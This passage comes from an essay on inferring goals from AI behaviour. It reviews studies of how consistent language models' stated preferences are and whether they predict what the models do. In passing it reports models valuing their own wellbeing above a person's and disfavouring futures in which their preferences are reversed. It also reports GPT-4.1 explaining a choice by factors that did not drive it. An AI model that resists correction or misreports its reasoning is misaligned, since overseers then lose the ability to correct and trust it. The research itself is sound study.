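In his pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases don't form separate groups that a few examples could pick out. Paying more for chocolate because of an irrelevant number looks a lot like paying more because of the taste, whereas racial bias and hindsight bias look quite different from both. The algorithm might sort its training examples correctly and then misclassify everything else. Making it more intelligent wouldn't help, because the examples don't determine where the boundary lies.

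People broadly agree that anchoring is a bias in humans, but for an AI system even the first few labels are hard to get, as Smith and colleagues found with deception.

### Looking inside the planner

The impossibility result is about policies, and two systems with the same policy can work differently inside. Researchers can inspect an AI system, so they may be able to see how it plans. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss this possibility in an appendix, with an example about poker.

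Alice has a hand that will beat Bob's unless he holds one particular pair of cards, and Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice can fold, which gives Bob the money, or call, in which case the better hand wins it. She calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that he holds the winning pair. These two explanations give her exactly opposite reward functions in this situation.

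Now suppose that Alice is a computer program. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards, and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour, and calls if it is below 50%. Someone reading the code can tell which version is trying to win the money, but, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, only if the variable called "chance of winning" really represents that chance.

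A neural network's activations aren't labelled, so researchers have to find out what they represent, and editing them can help. When Gilg and colleagues raised a signal in Gemma for one task, the model switched to that task. This is evidence against the explanation with no goal, at least as an account of how the network works, because a planner that ignored all rewards wouldn't respond to such a signal.

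Examining a network's internals doesn't settle whether its goal is reversed. Suppose a researcher finds that a network computes a score for each option and picks the option with the lowest score. She will probably call the score a cost and conclude that the network is trying to keep it low. Someone else could call it a reward and say that the network always chooses what it wants least. They would agree about every activation and the effect of every edit. The researcher's description is obviously more sensible, but she thinks so because she expects a system to be reasonably good at getting what it wants.

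The network may also contain no score to find. Dividing an agent into a planner and a reward function is a way of describing it, and the network may not have separate parts that correspond to the two. A preference could be a pattern in the behaviour of the whole network, as a traffic jam is a pattern in the movement of many cars. A researcher who inspected the parts would then still face much the same choice of descriptions.

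### Charity

Donald Davidson reached a similar point by asking how we interpret a speaker whose language we don't know. If a man utters a certain sentence whenever it rains, the interpreter naturally takes it to mean that it is raining, which assumes that he is usually right about the weather. But he could mean that it is dry and be wrong every time. Under Davidson's principle of charity, the interpreter should assume that speakers are mostly consistent and mostly right, by her own standards.

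The principle of charity assumes that speakers are mostly right as well as consistent. Researchers looking for a model's beliefs make the same assumption when they check a probe against facts that a capable model probably knows.

David Lewis applied charity to desires as well as beliefs. In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), the paper about Karl, he proposed that an interpreter should represent Karl as believing what he ought to believe and desiring what he ought to desire, given his life so far. Lewis allowed for mistakes and odd tastes if Karl's history would explain them. He added a separate principle of rationalisation, by which Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does.

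Rationalisation excludes most of the strange explanations of the travel agent's behaviour. A reward of zero gives the system no reason to book Cardiff over anywhere else, and a system that always picks what it likes least isn't acting for good reasons. Wanting to do exactly what one does is a reason of sorts, but charity about desires excludes it, because hardly anything in a normal life would lead someone to want that for its own sake.

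Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes. They infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and don't come from observation. Armstrong suggests that people interpret others partly by projecting their own beliefs and preferences onto them, which works fairly well among humans because they have much in common.

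Rationalisation probably carries over to an unfamiliar mind better than the other assumptions do. When a system reliably wins at chess, "it wants to win" identifies what it is doing well. The assumption is less safe for a system that often fails, since a failure could mean either poor planning or a different goal. Charity about beliefs also carries over to some extent, because a system that gets things done in the world must track many facts, and researchers can check which ones.

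Charity about desires is much harder to justify. Karl ought to want food, safety and company because he is a human being with a human upbringing. A researcher looking for dangerous goals in a language model can't begin by assuming that it has good ones, even though an interpreter could argue that it ought to want roughly what decent people want because it has learned from human writing and raters' approval.

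### Natural properties

Lewis later came to think that his principles were not enough. In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), he argued that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that they mark real similarities between things. Green is a fairly natural property, unlike "grue", which means green if someone examines the thing before a certain date and blue otherwise. Lewis held that an interpreter should favour beliefs and desires about natural properties. In one of his examples, the interpreter would attribute a basic desire for a long life rather than a desire for a long life unless one was born on a Monday, in which case one wants to live for an even number of weeks.

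Armstrong and Mindermann needed a reasonable programming language before they could compare the lengths of explanations, and Lewis in effect proposes one whose basic words stand for natural properties. Goals that look gerrymandered would need long descriptions in this language. One example is the goal of taking whatever action one's policy selects in each of a million different states.

Naturalness is most useful when the observer has seen only part of a system's behaviour, which is always the case in practice. The travel agent may want to book Cardiff, or to book Cardiff until 2030 and Amsterdam after that. Both goals fit everything it has done so far, but naturalness favours the first. Naturalness doesn't help with reversal, because wanting a short life is as natural, in Lewis's sense, as wanting a long one.

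Lewis thought that naturalness was a feature of the world and didn't depend on human interests, so it should apply to any mind. But a researcher can only compare the goals she thinks of. A network trained on booking records might respond to price, season and past complaints in a combination that no language has a word for. That goal would be long and awkward to describe in English, and she might reject it in favour of "it likes sunny places", which is easier to state but wrong. Someone could also deliberately train a system to switch destinations in 2030, and a preference for natural goals would then mislead the researcher.

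Training might supply a different kind of evidence. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, surveys theories of what makes an internal state represent something. One group, teleosemantic theories, explains what a state represents by its function, usually the function for which some process selected it. On such a theory, training could settle whether the network's score is a cost, without assuming that the system shares human values. If training preserved the scoring mechanism because choosing low scores led to good results, the mechanism's function is to keep the score low. But this ties the goal to what training rewarded, and a system may pursue something else in a new situation.

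### When the ambiguity is harmless

Daniel Dennett thought that much of this ambiguity needn't worry us. In his intentional stance, an observer predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as rational, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and expecting it to act accordingly. This works well for a chess computer, even if the observer knows nothing about its program. On Dennett's view, a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way really does have beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact about what they are.

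He accepted that two interpretations might sometimes fit equally well, and compared this to a crossword with two complete solutions. Such puzzles are possible but hard to construct, and they get harder as the grid gets larger. Likewise, a rich body of behaviour should rarely fit two interpretations that are really different.

The comparison suits potential shaping, where the rewards differ but the behaviour is the same in every environment. It fits the reversed pair less well, because reversing both the goal and the way the system acts on it turns any solution into another, however large the grid is. Dennett avoids that second solution by treating the system as rational from the start. Someone who only wants to predict the system loses nothing by doing this. A system that wants to cause harm and is good at it will behave the same way as one that wants to prevent harm but always does the opposite,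 and a developer should stop both.

The choice matters to anyone who wants to do what the system would want, or to give its goal to a better planner. Armstrong and Mindermann were mainly concerned with human preferences, where the purpose is to help people achieve what they want even when they plan badly. A researcher worried about what an AI system will do often needs only a description that predicts its behaviour in situations she hasn't seen.

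Dennett's approach suggests a way to test for that. Suppose the travel agent always books Cardiff by pressing the third button on a page. It may be aiming to book Cardiff, or it may have a habit of pressing the third button. The researcher can move Cardiff to the fifth button, then remove the button so that the system has to send an email. If it still books Cardiff, the assumption that it wants to do so has correctly predicted three different actions, while the assumption that it has a habit predicted only the first. An observer with the complete policy could still describe this behaviour as an elaborate habit, but she would have to add a rule for each obstacle.

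The test can't distinguish the goal of reaching Cardiff from the goal of getting something that always comes with it. If every route to Cardiff also earns the system's owner the largest commission, the researcher has to find a case where a route to another city earns more.

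## How consistent language models' stated choices are

Researchers can test for a goal by checking whether a system gets past obstacles to reach it, such as obstacles on the way to Cardiff, but they need a new experiment for each goal they suspect. Asking questions takes much less work, because a researcher can put thousands of them to a language model and check whether the answers fit a single ranking. The answers are only stated preferences, but if they kept contradicting one another, there would be no ranking to explain.

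### Turning answers into utilities

Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict utilities, which they first had to get from the models' answers. They asked each model which of two outcomes, labelled A and B, it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The outcomes included receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, a 10% fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact. They asked each question with the outcomes in both orders and usually repeated it ten times, because a model's answers can vary.

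Suppose a model chooses the kayak over $10 in 17 answers out of 20. To turn such percentages into utilities, the researchers used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as varying from one answer to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². In any one answer, the language model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The chance that it picks x over y is then

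P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the square root is 1 and the chance is Φ(1), or about 84%. If both variances are 2, the square root is 2 and the chance falls to Φ(0.5), or about 69%. A program searches for the means and variances that come closest to all the observed percentages at once.

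The gaps between these utilities measure how reliably the model picks one outcome over another, which isn't the same as how strongly it prefers that outcome. Someone might choose $11 over $10 every time and hardly care about the extra dollar. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured gaps by the risks an agent will take, so experiments are needed to find out whether the two measures agree.

The 500 outcomes on the full list form 124,750 pairs, so Mazeika and colleagues asked about only some of the pairs, favouring those that looked nearly tied and outcomes they hadn't yet compared often.

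### What changes with scale

The main text of *Utility Engineering* describes tests on 23 models, 18 open and five proprietary. They range in size from about half a billion parameters up to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and all are now old. Mazeika and colleagues compared the results with each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Property | Measure | Result in more capable models |
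|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness | Average confidence of choices across both orders | Higher |
| Transitivity | Chance that three outcomes form a circle | Lower, below 1% in the largest models |
| Fit | Accuracy of the fitted utilities on held-out choices | Higher |
| Expected utility | Difference between a lottery's utility and the average utility of its prizes | Smaller |
| Use in free answers | How often an open-ended answer names the outcome with the highest utility | Higher, over 60% in the largest models |

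Random answers would produce a circle 25% of the time, so the largest models were far from random. But the rate also depends on how far apart the outcomes are. In a Thurstonian model with variances of 0.5, three outcomes spaced 1 apart form a circle about 4% of the time, and three spaced 2 apart do so about 0.05% of the time. The list includes both an asteroid impact and a gift of $500,000, and such wide gaps lower the rate. The trend with scale is more informative than the rate, because every model faced the same list.

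The expected-utility test covered lotteries with stated chances, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. It also covered events whose chances the model had to judge for itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should be close to the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances. For such events, models with higher MMLU scores tended to have smaller errors (a correlation of −0.68). So in more capable models, the differences in utility inferred from how reliably a model chooses one option over another also come closer to describing how it values uncertain outcomes.

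The researchers also tested whether models value some states as means to others. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting states that could lead to either of two final states. In larger models, the utilities of all four states were closer to those implied by rewards for the final states alone. The match was much worse when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely.

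One free-answer question was which painting the model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The score of over 60% shows that the utilities carry over to a different form of question, although the model still only has to say what it would do.

### Always picking "A"

Averaging over both orders of the options matters because some answers depend only on the order. When GPT-4o chose between a car and $3,000, it answered "A" whichever option came first. In both orders, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "B" when it had no clear preference.

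Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a learned way of expressing indifference when the question doesn't offer that option. As evidence, they report that counting "always A" as a 50–50 preference makes the fitted utilities much better at predicting other choices.

A constant bias towards the first position would produce the same results. Suppose this bias has strength b and the model's real preference for the money over the car has strength d, which is negative if it prefers the car. The pull towards the money is d + b when the money comes first and d − b when it comes second. The order decides the answer only when d is between −b and b, which is what happens at $3,000. Averaging the two orders removes b and leaves d, so it should improve the fit whether "always A" expresses indifference or a bias that only shows when the options are close.

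The forced choice also doesn't distinguish indifference from a preferential gap, such as the one between the egg and the wedding album. Slightly improving one option would test for the difference here too. If GPT-4o is exactly indifferent between the car and $3,000, it should choose $3,100 over the car. If its answer still depends on the order of the options at $3,100 and $3,500, it would be a mistake to call the choice between the car and $3,000 a tie.

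Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, treat the order effect as a bias and measure it directly. They had 12 models choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk). The models had to answer with one letter and no reasoning. In some questions, A and B were the same portfolio, so an unbiased model would choose each letter half the time. They scored each model from 0, for always choosing the same letter, to 1, for no bias. Nine of the 12 models scored below 0.1, including GPT-4o at 0.009 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet at 0.000.

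This bias has no cost when the portfolios are identical. Buchanan and Foster corrected for it in most of their other tests by combining each question with its mirror image, and the models then did very well on several of them:

- Every model gave the higher probability to a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk.
- Whenever the researchers could apply their test of continuity, the model's preference changed sides as one portfolio gradually improved.
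- On triples of portfolios where two choices implied a third, the third choice agreed between 85.7% of the time (Claude 4.5 Haiku) and 100% of the time (four models).

The models did much worse on a test of whether irrelevant options affect a choice. The test adds a third portfolio, C, with a lower return and higher risk than both A and B. Nobody should want C, so adding it shouldn't change the odds of choosing A over B. Economists call this rule the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is different from the independence axiom for lotteries. If the odds change by a factor of r, the score is 2/(1 + r). For example, if the odds go from 2:1 to 6:1, r is 3 and the score is 0.5. Llama 3.1 8B did best, with an average of 0.92. The two Claude models averaged about 0.5, GPT-4o 0.30 and Gemma 4 0.12.

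Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable, but their strength isn't. This weakens the case for drawing strong conclusions from the size of a Thurstonian gap, which depends on the same choice probabilities.

### Changing the wording or the answer format

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities they estimated depended on how they asked the questions. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, rephrased them, changed the labels and placed them after long blocks of software code. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly. They ran these checks on only two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

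Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) also tested GPT-4o, along with four other models, and came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They used 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered on a four-point scale, such as from "very important" to "not at all important". They reversed the order of the possible answers, and they asked for either a number or the full text of an answer. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation of the differences between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

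Khan and colleagues also had the models compare cover letters in a hiring task. GPT-4o had rewritten the letters to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The format of the question again affected the models' preferences.

Both findings can be right, because the tests measure different things. Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders before comparing anything, which removes the kind of effect Khan and colleagues set out to find. Mazeika and colleagues also report correlations, which don't change when all the utilities shift by the same amount.

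A correlation across very different outcomes is also weak evidence of how consistently a model ranks outcomes it values almost equally. Suppose one wording gives four outcomes utilities of −3, 0.1, 0.2 and 3, and another gives them −3, 0.2, 0.1 and 3. The correlation is above 0.99, even though the two middle outcomes swap places. Survey questions on which countries differ only modestly are more like those two middle outcomes. So a researcher could probably trust GPT-4o's utilities to show that it ranks curing a disease above receiving a kayak, but would need to vary the format before trusting a fine distinction between two policies.

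### Ten lives for one

Some of the best-known results in *Utility Engineering* concern such distinctions. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare different numbers of lives saved in different countries, and fitted the utility of N lives in each country with the formula

U(N) = a × ln N + b

They calculated from these curves that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They note that the same model may deny this preference if someone asks it directly.

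An exchange rate can be large even when the preference behind it is weak. If both countries have the same a, the number of American lives that equal one Japanese life is e raised to the power of (b for Japan − b for the US)/a. This comes to 10 when the gap between the two b's is 2.3 times a. Consider two hypothetical models:

| | a | Gap in b | Chance of choosing one life in Japan over one in the US | Exchange rate |
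|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preference | 2 | 4.6 | almost 100% | 10 to 1 |
| Weak preference | 0.1 | 0.23 | about 59% | 10 to 1 |

The percentages assume variances of 0.5. The second model only slightly prefers Japan, but the number of lives barely affects its choices, so it takes ten American lives to offset that preference. The exchange rate alone doesn't show which kind of model GPT-4o is.

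Khan and colleagues report that high-level findings from *Utility Engineering* don't replicate when models can say they are indifferent between the alternatives. Forcing a choice may have made weak preferences, or none, look like firm values. But adding the option could also hide a preference. Developers train models to say that all lives matter equally, and "indifferent" is an easy way to say it, so this training affects the neutral answer as it does any other direct answer about values. Researchers could separate these explanations by varying the number of lives and recording when the model stops choosing "indifferent". If it still chose "indifferent" between one life and a thousand, it would be giving a stock answer.

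### Longer answers

Most people don't ask language models to answer just "A" or "B". *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) compared the values that ten models expressed in short and long answers. The models were a pretrained base model and a version trained as an assistant from each of five families.

For the short answers, each model chose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas. In one, Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status publicly. Disclosing it counts in favour of honesty and courage, among other values, and not disclosing it counts in favour of privacy and independence. Nair and Wang estimated a score for each of 301 values with TrueSkill, an algorithm designed to rate players in team video games. They treated the values behind the chosen action as the winning team.

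For the long answers, the model had to write 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those that reflected the values it preferred most. GPT-4o then labelled the values in each argument. A value that first appeared in the second of ten arguments scored −0.2 for that answer, and the researchers averaged each value's scores over the answers that included it.

The scores from short and long answers correlated only weakly, though training models as assistants modestly improved the match. The long answers didn't always agree with each other either. The five-argument versions matched the 10- and 20-argument versions less well than those two matched each other.

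Part of the mismatch may come from the measurements. A writer may open with the most familiar argument instead of the one she cares about most, and a model trained on people's essays may do the same despite the instructions. One model, OLMo, gave inconsistent rankings when the researchers repeated the same request for ten arguments, so its short answers could hardly have matched them. All the models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The results still show that a ranking fitted to one-word choices can be a poor guide to which considerations a model puts first when it writes at length.

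### Asking for amounts

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, August 2026) tested six newer models against a stricter standard. The models read short descriptions of a customer's preferences and made judgements in dollars about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Some questions asked for the most the customer would pay for an item. Others described two offers with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the customer indifferent between them.

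Suppose a model says that a customer would pay up to $300 for room X, which costs $200, and up to $340 for room Y, which costs $260. Room X is then worth $100 more than its price and room Y $80 more, so Y's price would have to fall by $20 to make the offers equally good. If the model instead says that Y's price would have to rise by $10, its answers differ by $30 and favour different rooms.

Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 such questions, 15 times each, and looked for a single dollar value per item that would fit all the average answers. They divided the questions into nine groups by type of item and description of the customer. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, failed the statistical test for consistency in all nine groups, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed it in four. The best-fitting values left an average error of 1.6% to 6.1% of the typical price for flights and apartments,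 but 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. The researchers caution against comparing the types of item directly because the sets of questions differed.

Answers to the two kinds of question disagreed by more than chance in 41.7% to 87.5% of comparisons, depending on the model, and clearly favoured different offers in 2.1% to 12.5%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rate of these reversals and GPT-5.5 tied for the lowest, so capability doesn't seem to guarantee consistency here. A lower failure rate isn't always a good sign. Qwen had the fewest detectable disagreements and the largest error on hotels, presumably because its answers varied more, which makes a real disagreement harder to detect.

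Another test compared a direct judgement about two offers with the sum of judgements along a path between them. If moving from A to B is worth $10 and moving from B to C is worth $10, moving from A to C should be worth $20. The sums differed from the direct answers in 6.2% to 68.8% of comparisons, but the differences were generally smaller and rarely changed which offer was preferred.

This fits with the high transitivity Buchanan and Foster found. A model that valued the move from A to C at $50 would still rank the three offers consistently, and only its amounts would be wrong. A few models can rank portfolios without circular preferences, but none of the models Ford and colleagues audited gave dollar amounts that all fitted one set of values. They tested only one wording of each kind of question. They also point out that people's stated prices are inconsistent too, so a comparison with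 human answers would be useful.

### What a good fit shows

If a utility function predicts a model's answers well, one ranking can summarise those answers. The ranking could come from a goal of the system, but it could also come from a character the model has learned to play, regularities in the human writing it learned to predict, or a habit of answering certain questions in a certain way.

The audit shows that a model can be fairly consistent about preferences that aren't its own. The preferences belonged to customers whom Ford and colleagues had invented, and for flights, the best-fitting values left an error of only 2.1% to 5.0% of the typical price. Someone who fitted utilities to those answers would learn about the customer in the prompt, or what the model expects of such customers.

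Mazeika and colleagues found something similar with politicians. They began each question with a line such as "You are Joe Biden" and fitted utilities to Llama 3.3 70B's answers. The utilities for its versions of Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. Two sets of utilities couldn't match as closely as 0.98 if either were mostly noise. One model can therefore produce several stable but very different rankings, and changing a name is enough to switch between them. Without a name in the prompt, the model answers as the assistant its developer trained it to be, and the ranking might belong to that character alone. The probes that Gilg and colleagues trained on Gemma suggest the same thing, since their readings reversed when the model played an evil character.

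Some evidence suggests that part of the ranking comes from human text. Many of the outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, have no obvious use for a language model, so the answers may reflect what people would say. GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and larger sums up to five years later closely fit hyperbolic discounting, a pattern people show when they buy gym memberships they don't use. The fit was closer in more capable models. A system with no use for money would be unlikely to develop this pattern independently.

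The utilities of different developers' models also become more alike as the models become more capable. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this is because the models learn from much of the same text. But developers also train their assistants in similar ways, which could produce the same convergence, so comparing finished assistants can't distinguish the two explanations. Comparing each assistant with its base model is more informative. Nair and Wang found that consistency rose modestly after assistant training, which suggests that the training contributes something, although base models may also have answered less consistently because they are worse at following instructions.

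Some of the rankings do not look like common human opinion. GPT-4o's answers ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and larger models gave lower utilities to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. A system with goals to protect would probably give such answers, but so would one trained on a lot of fiction about self-interested machines.

Deliberate training gives the clearest evidence about where a ranking can come from, because the researchers know what they put in. Buchanan and Foster scored portfolios with the formula

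V = μ − β × (μ² + σ²)

where μ is now the expected return, σ is the standard deviation, and a higher β means more aversion to risk. The untrained models had values of β between about 0.003 and 0.011. This is enough to change decisions. Take one portfolio with a return of 8% and a standard deviation of 15%, and another with 12% and 30%. With β at 0.003 they score about 7.1 and 8.9, so the riskier one wins, and with β at 0.011 they score about 4.8 and 0.5.

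They then trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B towards a β of 0.0001 and another towards 0.0045. On new questions, the copies' choices implied values of 0.000087 and 0.00456. The formula explained over 99% of the variation in how strongly the copies favoured one portfolio over the other. The training also nearly eliminated the bias towards one letter. The longer of the two training runs took about two and a half hours.

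Someone who tested these copies without knowing their history would find near-perfect investors with different attitudes to risk. It would be reasonable to say each copy has the preference the researchers trained into it, at least for one-letter choices between portfolios. But the excellent fit wouldn't show whether a copy would act on that preference when managing an account or had only learned which letter to produce.

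Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer their questions as a simulated assembly of American citizens would, which raised its agreement with the assembly from 73.2% to 90.6% on questions left out of training. After training, its open-ended answers named the outcome with the highest utility 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6%. The training therefore mostly preserved the link between the model's forced choices and its open-ended answers, though that link was already weak in this small model.

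Swapping the options exposes a habit of choosing the first one, and changing the labels exposes a preference for the letter A, but a habit that depends on content is much harder to detect. A model might always choose whichever outcome sounds more generous, even when the order, labels or language changed. This habit would produce few circles and a good fit, just as a goal of helping people would. To tell the habit from the goal, a researcher would have to see what the model does when being generous means losing something.

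## Whether stated preferences predict what models do

A shopper may say in a survey that she would pay more for fair-trade coffee, then buy the cheapest jar. Economists call her survey answer a stated preference. They infer a revealed preference from what someone does when the choice has consequences, as with her purchase. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) summarises the usual explanation for the difference, which is that people's statements tend to reflect their ideals, their intentions and what sounds respectable, while their behaviour also reflects constraints and trade-offs.

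The distinction is harder to apply to a language model. The shopper speaks in the survey and spends money in the shop, but a model produces text in both cases. If it picks "A" in a story about buying coffee, it pays nothing and gets no coffee. Text can have consequences, such as when a program runs it or a person takes its advice, but in many experiments it has none. In those experiments, the "revealed preference" researchers report is only an answer to a more detailed question.

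### Principles and written actions

Gu and colleagues wrote 23 general questions and several specific scenarios for each. GPT-4.1 said it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then chose to swerve a car away from five pedestrians when this would hit one other person, but not when it would hit two. Gu and colleagues count the refusal to hit two people as a deviation from the stated principle, but it doesn't seem to be one, because someone can accept one death to save five and still think two is too many.

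Another question was whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, which is not about the model's own preferences. GPT-4.1 said yes. It chose the better-looking partner when playing a man called Peter and the richer one when playing a woman called Kate, although the scenarios differed only in the names. It explained Kate's choice by compatibility and never mentioned gender, so its explanation was a poor guide to what had affected its choice.

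Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral answers to an average of 84% of the general questions but chose an option in specific scenarios. Gu and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it had stated too few principles to match against its choices.

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) ran a larger comparison on seven models. They asked each model how much it agreed with 56 values, such as honesty and social power, in 132 settings that combined 12 countries with 11 topics. They then had the model choose between two written actions, one expressing the value and one rejecting it. GPT-4o-mini's actions matched its statements best, with a score of 0.564, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's matched worst, with 0.179.

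These scores make the mismatch look larger than it is because they are F1 scores, which don't count matches on one of the two possible answers. Here they apparently leave out the cases where a model agreed with a value and chose the action expressing it. GPT-4o-mini's statement and action conflicted in 1,144 of 7,392 cases, or about 15%.

Some of those conflicts may come from the actions chosen to represent the values. For example, one action meant to express social power was choosing the family's health care provider and making sure everyone complied. A model could reject social power as a value and still think one person should organise the family's health care.

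### Stated and implied costs in medicine

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, compared statements and decisions that are easier to put on the same scale. They gave models descriptions of patients and asked, in separate prompts, for the probability of an illness and for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. They used many such decisions to estimate how heavily the model weighted a missed case relative to a false alarm. They also asked the model to state this ratio.

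Leaving deferral aside, a model that states a ratio of nine, meaning that a missed illness is nine times as bad as a false alarm, should diagnose the illness whenever its probability is above 10%, as in Smolin and Wilder's tests. If the model does so only above 25%, its decisions imply a ratio of three. A doctor who relied on the stated ratio would expect the model to catch cases that it misses.

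The models included GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Their decisions were fairly consistent, though far from perfectly. All of them struggled to describe the costs that best explained their decisions, and to adopt costs that the prompt specified. The implied costs depend on the probabilities the models stated, but Yamin and colleagues also asked for the probabilities in other ways, and the results didn't change significantly.

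### A prize for good writing

In all these experiments, the model only picks an option. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether a model would work harder for an outcome it had said it preferred.

Zhou and Ackerman studied seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. Each model chose between pairs of outcomes in four domains. Three domains involved saving different numbers of people of various religions, people of various nationalities, or animals of various species, and the fourth consisted of political policies. Zhou and Ackerman fitted Thurstonian utilities to the answers, as Mazeika and colleagues had done. The utilities predicted choices left out of the fitting with a mean accuracy of 94.4%. Among policies, DeepSeek V3.2 ranked a $2 trillion Green New Deal highest and a total ban on abortion lowest.

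The models then did four kinds of writing:

- essays
- abstracts for grant proposals
- incident postmortems, which are reports on what went wrong in a technical failure
- translations from Chinese into English

Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, the model wrote two entries on the same task, one with an outcome from the top third of its own ranking at stake and one with an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which entry was better without being told either outcome. They saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

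Zhou and Ackerman also checked whether anything could change the quality of the writing. They urged the model to try as hard as possible, called it "world-class" instead of "skilled", or offered a prize that would fund something harmful.

| Comparison | How often the entry from the first condition won, excluding ties | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
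| Appeal to try hard against no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" against "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Across the 28 combinations of seven models and four tasks, offering a preferred outcome never clearly improved the writing, while the appeal to try hard clearly improved it in 25. The appeal also changed the texts in measurable ways, such as making postmortems about 66 words longer.

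The judges declared a tie in 54% of the 8,400 comparisons between preferred and less preferred outcomes. If each tie counts as half a win for each side, the preferred outcome's share of wins is only about 50.6%.

Zhou and Ackerman tested several explanations for the lack of an effect. A larger gap between the two utilities didn't reliably predict a larger difference in quality. Letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't help. The models were also capable of writing better entries. Their entries for preferred outcomes were no better than their ordinary ones, and the appeal to try hard had easily produced better entries than those. On a set of programming problems, the models solved 57.7% when offered a preferred outcome, 59.5% when offered a less preferred one and 57.3% when offered nothing.

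### What the missing effect means

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the fitted utilities don't describe desires that motivate a model the way similar preferences might motivate an animal. They think a worrying preference in a choice test isn't necessarily a safety concern.

But a system can value an outcome without thinking that its essay will help bring the outcome about. Let u be the value of the outcome compared with getting nothing, q the amount by which extra effort raises the chance of getting it, and k the cost of that effort. Extra effort is worthwhile only if

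q × u > k

If the model treats the sponsor as fictional, q is 0 and no outcome is worth any effort, not even saving 1,000 lives. That belief would be reasonable, since the sponsor was fictional.

The harmful prizes were just as fictional, however, and they made the writing worse, so the models do sometimes respond to imaginary consequences. Someone who still thinks the utilities describe real desires could reply that this response is a reflex. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, and a poor essay for such a cause may be a mild form of refusal that doesn't depend on the essay's chance of winning.

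Another difficulty is that many of the less preferred outcomes were still good. Saving one person ranks below saving 1,000, but a system that cared about people would want to do either. If it had no reason to limit its effort, it would write its best essay in both cases, and the judges would see no difference. This can't explain why the entries were no better than those written with no outcome at stake, unless the model also thought its effort wouldn't affect the outcome.

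The political policies avoid this difficulty. A system that strongly opposed a ban on abortion, and believed the sponsor's claim that winning would fund it, would have a reason to write badly. Yet Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable link between the utility gap and writing quality in any of the four domains.

A system might also have real preferences but think that it should do its job well regardless. Many translators would do equally careful work for clients they like and dislike. The experiment is good evidence that the fitted utilities had little effect on how well these models wrote, but much weaker evidence that they would have no effect on what the models write when the task leaves the content open. Zhou and Ackerman acknowledge that preferences could affect behaviour in settings they didn't test, and that they didn't test the latest frontier models because of the cost.

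### Advice, refusals and accuracy

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute examined both kinds of behaviour. They had five unnamed frontier models compare 72 possible donation recipients. The rankings from pairwise choices closely matched those the models gave when asked to rank the whole list, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

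In separate conversations, a simulated user asked each model which of two recipients to donate to. The models' advice closely matched their stated preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This matters to users, who may not know that the model favours one recipient. But the match is weak evidence of a motive, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question, and one habit could produce both answers.

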